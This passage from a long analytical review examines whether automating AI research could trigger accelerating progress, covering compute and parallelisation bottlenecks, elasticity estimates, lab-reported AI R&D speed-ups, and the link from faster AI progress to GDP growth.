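| 50% | 1.3 (2.5) | 2 (4) | 8 (16) |
| 90% | 2.2 (22) | 10 (100) | 1,000 (10,000) |
| 99% | 4.6 (464) | 100 (10,000) | 1 million (100 million) |

An elasticity below 1 therefore limits research effort, but the limit may be high enough for growth to accelerate for a long time. Near the limit, better technology no longer adds research effort, and growth fades as it does with a fixed number of researchers.

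### Computing power for experiments

AI laboratories use chips to run AI researchers, to test their ideas and to train the next model, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage in any of these uses can weaken the loop. The dispute is mostly about experiments. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, but the stock of chips is fixed. Whether growth accelerates then depends on σ between researchers and experimental computing power:

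- If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times the share of research spending that goes to researchers must exceed β. Ho and Whitfill put that share at one third, which cuts their estimate of the return to research for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.
- If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, but the estimates given earlier are above zero.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies respond to prices. If the price of computing power falls by 90% relative to researchers' wages, a company with σ = 0.5 uses about three times as much computing power per researcher, so computing's share of its budget falls. A company with σ = 2 uses 100 times as much, so the share rises. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took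 headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two measures of the computing input. When they used raw computing power, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had shifted spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so fast, yet companies spent a rising share on them, as they would if they could not do without them. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

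The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is fragile too, since calculating chip prices another way lowers it to 0.89. On the other hand, if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it.

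The size of σ matters as well as whether it is above or below 1. If experiments take two thirds of research spending, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would multiply research effort by 27 at σ = 0.89, by 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and by only 1.05 at σ = 0.1.

The underlying disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. If researchers can keep using experiments of that size, each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. Neither becomes scarce, so the condition is λ > β whatever the value of σ. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, the number of experiments doesn't rise, because the same algorithms also increase the effective size of those models. The earlier evidence that many improvements help only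 at large scale favours the more pessimistic view.

### Research tasks that machines do badly

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the ceiling to research in any field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and σ. The laboratory can move money to whatever is scarce, so the higher of the two ceilings applies, where *s* is the machines' share of research spending. That share is about a third today if all spending other than labour is counted as spending on machines.

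With σ = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Change in the machines | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now become infinitely productive | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks machines do now become infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| The same, and machines take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 times |
| The same, and machines take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 times |

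The first row is included because much of what counts as machine work involves microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which greater intelligence does not directly improve. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks that people now do. If they took over 60%, they would also have to become roughly 100 times as productive. At 80%, they would have to become about ten times as productive.

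All these figures describe the initial speed-up. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, a 225-fold rise in research effort eventually makes technology only 5.7 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

The value of 0.5 has some support. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. However, it looked at differences between members of research teams, not between machines and people. Jones also argues from experience that economics has not advanced in proportion to the speed of its computing. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. New tools also create new work for people, as they did in particle physics.

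Fields differ in how much they rely on experiments. Jones expects superintelligent machines to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but drug development much less, because so much of it is experiments. AI research is mostly thinking and coding, but its experiments need many chips, so results from either kind of field may be a misleading guide to it.

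Test scores can hide poor performance on some tasks because they usually average across questions, letting good answers make up for bad ones in a way that good work on one part of a rocket's design can't make up for bad work on another. Jones suggests breaking a real project into its tasks, as the PaperBench benchmark does by dividing the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded parts. Researchers could then measure σ directly by improving the work on some parts and seeing how much the whole project gains.

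### Limits on working in parallel

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, but it applies the same discount at every scale. With λ = 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes discoveries come ten times as fast, and multiplying it by a trillion makes them come a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such rule can hold as the number of researchers grows without limit.

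His example is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop the simulator first. The limit can therefore rise as tools improve, though it is finite at any given moment.

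Trammell calls whatever lets people or machines divide research, do it simultaneously and combine the results *parallelisation technology*. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the researchers themselves. He thinks that researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past, which would explain why growth models could ignore the other. Automation might reverse that, with three possible outcomes:

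- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

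A simplified version illustrates these cases with numbers. Suppose 1% better software supplies 1% more AI researchers, but only *p*% more can work usefully at once. If that limit applies from the start and *p* is below 1, then ε = λ*p* − β. The table uses λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and initial growth of 110% a year.

| *p* | ε | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.2 | Becomes infinite after 4.5 years |
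| 0.8 | 0.08 | Becomes infinite after 11.4 years |
| 0.67 | 0 | Stays at 110% a year |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Fades |

The return to research is 1.5 in every row. A value above 1 is still necessary for an explosion, but it is no longer enough.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. The first is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Faster chips would finish each experiment sooner, but additional chips only allow more experiments at once. Running every possible experiment at once is also impossible, because a model with ten trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter can take only two values. The second reason is that researchers must coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit those results together.

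To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The period has to be fixed because ideas also get harder to find over time, which could be mistaken for the effect of the limit. One candidate problem is training a small language model, NanoGPT, more efficiently. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has estimated that each 1% improvement on this problem costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the tools raise the limit.

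Some recent experiments come close to this design. In *Agensh* (2026), AI agents had six hours to rebuild an existing document converter. A single agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. The first seven doublings of the number of agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added an average of 1.4. Part of the slowdown may be due to the remaining tests being harder, and rebuilding a known program is not the same as doing research.

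In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. The exception was the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which the best number of parallel agents grows with the square root of the computing budget. By that formula, a laboratory with 100 times the computing budget should run ten times as many agents for ten times as long. This is what one would expect if much of the work has to happen in sequence.

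Much larger groups have succeeded. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand OpenAI agents working at once solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the result does not show how much the group's size contributed.

### More efficient AI and more capable AI

Counting AI researchers also assumes that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His October 2026 model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, so raising it is like adding researchers. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

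The table gives total research effort, measured in human researchers, under his formula for a laboratory with 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5.

| AI labour, in human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 9,920 | 505,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a thousand times as much AI labour raises research effort by 10%, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. If AI labour stays at that thousandfold level, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Lasting acceleration on a fixed stock of chips therefore requires increases in both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks it can do.

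Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and growth accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The return for efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier. The return for capability measures how fast the ceiling set by human tasks rises as research inputs grow. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, and that software accounts for 46% of the trend. With σ at 0.61, he estimates a return of 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22).

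When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He does not present the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and it could be too high or too low. The capability estimate extrapolates from only 96 tasks. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even if both returns exceed 1. Finally, the model treats superhuman research judgment only as a gain in efficiency, so it may understate what such judgment could achieve.

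### How automated researchers might get round the limits

Coordination should be easier for AI than for people. Trammell accepts that copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, and he expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that coordinates the others uses at most 0.51% of the text the system processes. Organisation also helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote chip code that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents working independently.

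Agents that communicate easily can still have similar ideas. The four agents in *Athanor* (2026), all copies of one model, settled on the same source of training data within an hour and tested few alternatives. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains.

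A shortage of experiments may also matter less if AI chooses them better. *TasteVal* (2026) treats this as a separate channel of feedback, in which better judgment yields more progress per unit of computing power used for experiments. This channel can sustain acceleration only if judgment keeps improving, and even perfect judgment would leave some experiments that have to be run.

Automating more tasks also raises the ceilings. With σ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples the ceiling, so a laboratory that did this every year would raise its ceiling fourfold a year. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, rapid automation overcomes bottlenecks in this way. The economic loop also eases the shortage of chips, but it is slower than a loop that runs on software alone because it has to wait for new chip factories. If experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models,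 more chips help only when laboratories use them to run more experiments instead of training still bigger models.

### Telling the limits apart in data

All these limits make progress flatten as the number of AI researchers grows, so a laboratory can't tell from the flattening alone which limit is the cause. It could find out by adding one thing at a time and holding the rest constant.

| What speeds up research most | Likely limit | Other signs |
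|---|---|---|
| More chips for experiments | Experimental computing power | Ideas wait longer for a test |
| More people | Tasks AI does badly | Human work concentrates on a few kinds of task |
| More time, or faster chips | Steps that must happen in sequence | Agents spend more of their time waiting for results |
| Better coordination or more varied agents | Coordination | New proposals increasingly repeat old ones |
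| Cheaper AI labour | Efficiency | AI can do the work, but laboratories cannot afford enough of it |

The laboratory should assign computing budgets at random, as in the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Otherwise it may give the most chips to its most promising projects, and the chips will seem more useful than they are.

AI's share of research spending is harder to interpret. In Benjamin Jones's model, the share falls when AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks, because spending shifts to the tasks that still limit research. It rises when AI takes over new tasks. A rising share may therefore mean that AI can replace the scarce inputs that limit research, or only that it can do more kinds of work.

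A limit can also stay hidden until research effort gets close to it. In the laboratory above, with AI able to do 90% of tasks, raising AI labour from 1,000 to 10,000 makes research effort five times as large. The next hundredfold increase less than doubles it, whereas extrapolating from the first increase would suggest a rise of about 25-fold.

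## Measuring the feedback inside AI laboratories

Laboratories can measure how strongly better AI already speeds up AI research, though they cannot observe a limit they have not yet reached. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this effect from three numbers, one for each step in the feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort further improves the algorithms.

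### The 15% threshold

Progress in AI becomes self-sustaining if the strengths of the three steps multiply to more than one:

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1.

The first number, *r*, is the return to research. The second, *u*, is the proportional gain in research effort when AI systems gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The last number, 6.5, measures how much the index rises when algorithms improve. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, and a doubling raises it by 4.5 points.

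Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of 1 for *r* and take the 6.5 from the relationship between models' index scores and the computing power used to train them. *u* must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At exactly that value, making algorithms 1% better adds 0.065 points to the index, which raises research effort by 1%, and the extra effort makes the algorithms another 1% better.

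The paper makes a rough estimate of the actual value by comparing two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

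The three numbers then multiply to 0.56. Each 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. This feedback is substantial, but each round adds less than the one before, so growth in the outside inputs still drives progress.

The verdict is sensitive to *r*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year, while Epoch AI's best guess, given earlier, was tenfold. The table holds growth in research effort at threefold a year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use.

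| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Research effort each point must add | Rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.63 | 24% | 49-fold |
| Threefold | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| Sixfold | 1.63 | 9.4% | 4.5-fold |
| Tenfold | 2.10 | 7.3% | 3.2-fold |

If the fourfold gain were accurate and efficiency really grew tenfold a year, the loop would already be self-sustaining.

### Why 9% may be too high

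The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high. The gain in speed is larger than the gain in value because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Over the same 16 points, a twofold gain works out to 4.3% per point, and a 1.4-fold gain to 2.1%.

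Even those answers may overstate how much AI helps. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced software developers slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

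The figure also covers only engineers' tasks, whereas *u* covers all research effort, including experiments. If people's work accounts for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 1, making that work four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per point.

The two halves of the calculation also cover different models. The engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are measured up to Opus 4.8. Individual index scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so the index can't reliably distinguish two successive models one point apart.

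### Why the true value may be higher, and rising

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would be 9% per point, but the last four points would have added 17% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect a pattern like this. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those early models were of little use to them.

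The respondents to METR's survey were less optimistic. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The forecast gain of 25% in the second year is about half the estimated gain of 54% in the first.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate *u* without relying on self-reported productivity. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer imply that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, *u* equals this percentage, γ, times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. With γ at 30%, that share would have to exceed 51% for the loop to sustain itself. With γ at 15%, even a share of 100% would be slightly too low.

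No laboratory publishes this share. It was probably small until coding agents arrived, and it has grown quickly since, judging by the hundredfold rise OpenAI reported in the fraction of its research computing power used by such agents. That is the best reason to think *u* is rising. Publishing the share would do more than another survey to establish whether *u* is rising.

### Better experiments as a second channel

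The calculation so far leaves out the other channel, in which more capable AI chooses better experiments. *TasteVal*, a benchmark by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, measures this ability separately from programming skill.

The model under test acts as a researcher on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. It describes each experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the model is compared with the best human attempt. A model that matches that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a *compute multiplier* of 2, because its judgment has the same effect as doubling the chip's speed.

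The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Relative to general ability, it now doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch index, or 15% per point (uncertainty range 8% to 22%).

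Jaffe and Sherburn add this channel to the three-number test. If AI directs all experiments,

*u* = γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.15 × (share on experiments).

The table applies their formula to three ways of dividing a research budget. The loop sustains itself when *u* is above 15.4%.

| People / AI researchers / experiments | *u* if γ = 15% | *u* if γ = 22.5% | *u* if γ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
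| 0% / 50% / 50% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| 33% / 57% / 10% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

If the laboratory employs no people, the feedback loop passes the test for most values of γ. If a third of the budget still goes to people, it passes only when γ is high and experiments are a small part of spending. The result therefore describes a fully automated laboratory, which does not yet exist.

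*TasteVal* also feeds its result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. With parameters that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, judgment about experiments doubles about every eight index points. Replacing eight with *TasteVal*'s 4.6 raises the share of simulations in which better judgment alone keeps AI research accelerating from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call both exercises naive extrapolations because they assume that judgment about large experiments improves as fast as judgment about small ones.

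There are reasons to doubt that assumption. The models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the models are getting much faster at reaching a given result, but their best results are improving no faster than before. Every problem comes with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. And of 540 solutions they examined, none contained a component that was new to the literature. (Neither did any of the experts' solutions, so this is partly a fact about 40-hour problems.)

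The benchmark also doesn't test how well the models choose which problems to work on. Some of its other biases understate the models' ability. Running the models cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and they might have done better with a larger budget.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures more often measure how much of the work AI does than how much it speeds up research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI completed about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in early 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic bases the estimate on ratings by its own models.

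Taken at face value, the 26% figure represents a striking change in how the company works, but it also implies a limit on the speed-up. If people do the other 74% without help, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research effort can rise at most 1.8-fold, even with unlimited AI labour and with people moving to the tasks that remain. In practice AI also helps with the tasks that people lead, so the limit is higher, but the 26% figure alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

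Lines of code are easy to count, but their effect on research is harder to estimate. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If code and all other inputs matter equally to research, and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code makes research 2.8 times as productive when the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and 1.8 times when it is 0.5. Both figures assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because code that takes little effort to produce is often of little value. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate the gain in research from Anthropic's eightfold figure, and notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

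OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Both figures measure inputs, so an agent that runs all night on a dead end raises both. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown too. It expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because the work agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

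Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. In September, it reported that over the previous six months people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In November, it estimated that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

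A doubled success rate does not mean that research output has doubled. The mix of tasks changes as researchers learn what agents can do, and the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which are probably common in research. The tasks also include little of the work of deciding what to study. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It based this finding on its overall output, measured by an internal index of capabilities that had kept rising at a steady rate. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in its recent gains.

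Both statements can be true, because AI may now supply part of the growth in research effort needed to keep progress steady. Progress would then depend heavily on AI without getting faster. But a steady index also means that this feedback has not yet visibly accelerated progress at Google DeepMind.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from METR, an outside evaluator that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews and internal data, though Anthropic removed most of the data from the parts of the published version where it mattered most. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast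 since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year.

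Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial for a forecast, but it matters if a company has tied its safety measures to a factor of 2.

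A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the three-number model, if staff and chips kept growing at the same rate, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually make the index rise twice as fast as it would with no feedback, and a strength of 0.56 would make it rise 2.3 times as fast. METR's finding therefore fits the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues rather well. It would also fit a loop above the threshold, because a pace that keeps accelerating would reach double at some point. If the pace went on rising after the growth of staff and chips had levelled off, that would be evidence that the loop sustains itself.

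The index's growth has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. Coding agents were not yet doing much research, so a change in training methods can produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic.

Industry totals can also mislead because they can accelerate even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, which pays for chips, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total speeds up because the faster company becomes a larger part of it. If one company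 has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### Progress that chips paid for

Every estimate of this kind has to separate the effect of better research from the effect of more computing power. Doubling the computing power used in training raises the index by 4.5 points, more than a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. An analyst who missed such a doubling would credit AI researchers with gains that came from the extra computing power Anthropic had bought. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

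The 6.5 in the calculation has the same weakness. It measures how the index responds to training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume the index responds equally to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence against this assumption, since they find that many improvements help only at large scale. In the extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only while there are enough chips to exploit them, so with a fixed stock of chips capability eventually stops rising. If a gain in efficiency raised capability half as much as an equal gain in computing power, *u* would have to be 31% instead of 15%.

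If laboratories published their efficiency gains at several training scales, outsiders could see how much of the progress came without extra chips.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The Epoch index and METR's assessment both rely mostly on tasks with clear answers. AI research contains many such tasks. For example, an agent can run a modified training program to see whether the change lowers the error. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

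The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while AI got no better at work that is hard to check. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if gains in algorithms keep carrying over to them. Suppose the loops inside AI research add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency also reduces the rate at which further gains carry over by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows.

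Acceleration might be narrow because data run short. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it can't do this as easily in fields where feedback is slow or subjective. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The distinction is a simplification, because an AI system optimising only for benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

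Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so estimates of *u* may become less reliable just when they matter most.

### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasts about automated research concern different milestones. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

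Both statements are about whether AI can do the work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) instead reports forecasts about the speed of progress. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective computing power (chips combined with better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Both groups answered in August 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic, and would probably give higher figures now.

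Someone could accept Clark's 60% and still doubt that growth in AI capabilities will sustain itself, for the same reasons that count against Good's argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the gains from newer systems as "likely approaching" the threshold. It bases this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so it adds no independent estimate of how close the gains are to the threshold.

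## Going from faster AI progress to faster GDP growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use, and each product counts according to what people pay for it. AI progress could accelerate while GDP growth hardly changes, because people often spend less in total on a product once it becomes cheap.

### Cheap goods lose weight

A sector's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of spending times its own growth rate. A sector with 2% of spending that grows 50% a year adds one percentage point. To keep adding a point at that growth rate, it must keep its share of spending, and the share shrinks if its price falls and buyers buy only a little more. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did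 two centuries ago, while factories have become vastly more productive, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

Computers are the clearest modern case. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere, because their price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

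Software is about 2% of US GDP. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else, σ, is 0.5. Suppose also that software output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third, while everything else stays as it was.

| Year | Software output rises | Software's share of GDP afterwards | Added to GDP that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.0% | 1.0% |
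| 2 | 4-fold | 0.25% | 0.76% |
| 3 | 16-fold | 0.016% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 256-fold | 0.00006% | 0.016% |

In this case, software improves faster than exponentially, but it adds less to GDP each year. Even free and unlimited software would raise GDP by only 2% in total.

Jones and Tonetti do the same calculation, applying the ceiling formula for research tasks to GDP, for all work that a person could do remotely at a computer. They put this work at a third of GDP.

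| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These are gains in the level of GDP, so their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A 50% gain adds 8.4% a year if it takes five years and 1.4% a year if it takes thirty. The software column also covers only what software does now. If cheap software becomes able to do a bookkeeper's job, the gain from automating that job is additional to the gain in the column. GDP growth therefore depends mainly on how fast machines take over tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*.

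### Seventy years of automation, task by task

National accounts record what firms pay for labour and machines, but not which tasks the machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches and summarises sources, to list for each sector at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do. The system then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates.

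In US private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%. The *automation rate*, the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, therefore averaged about 1.7%. In the computer industry, it was 4.2% between 1987 and 2017.

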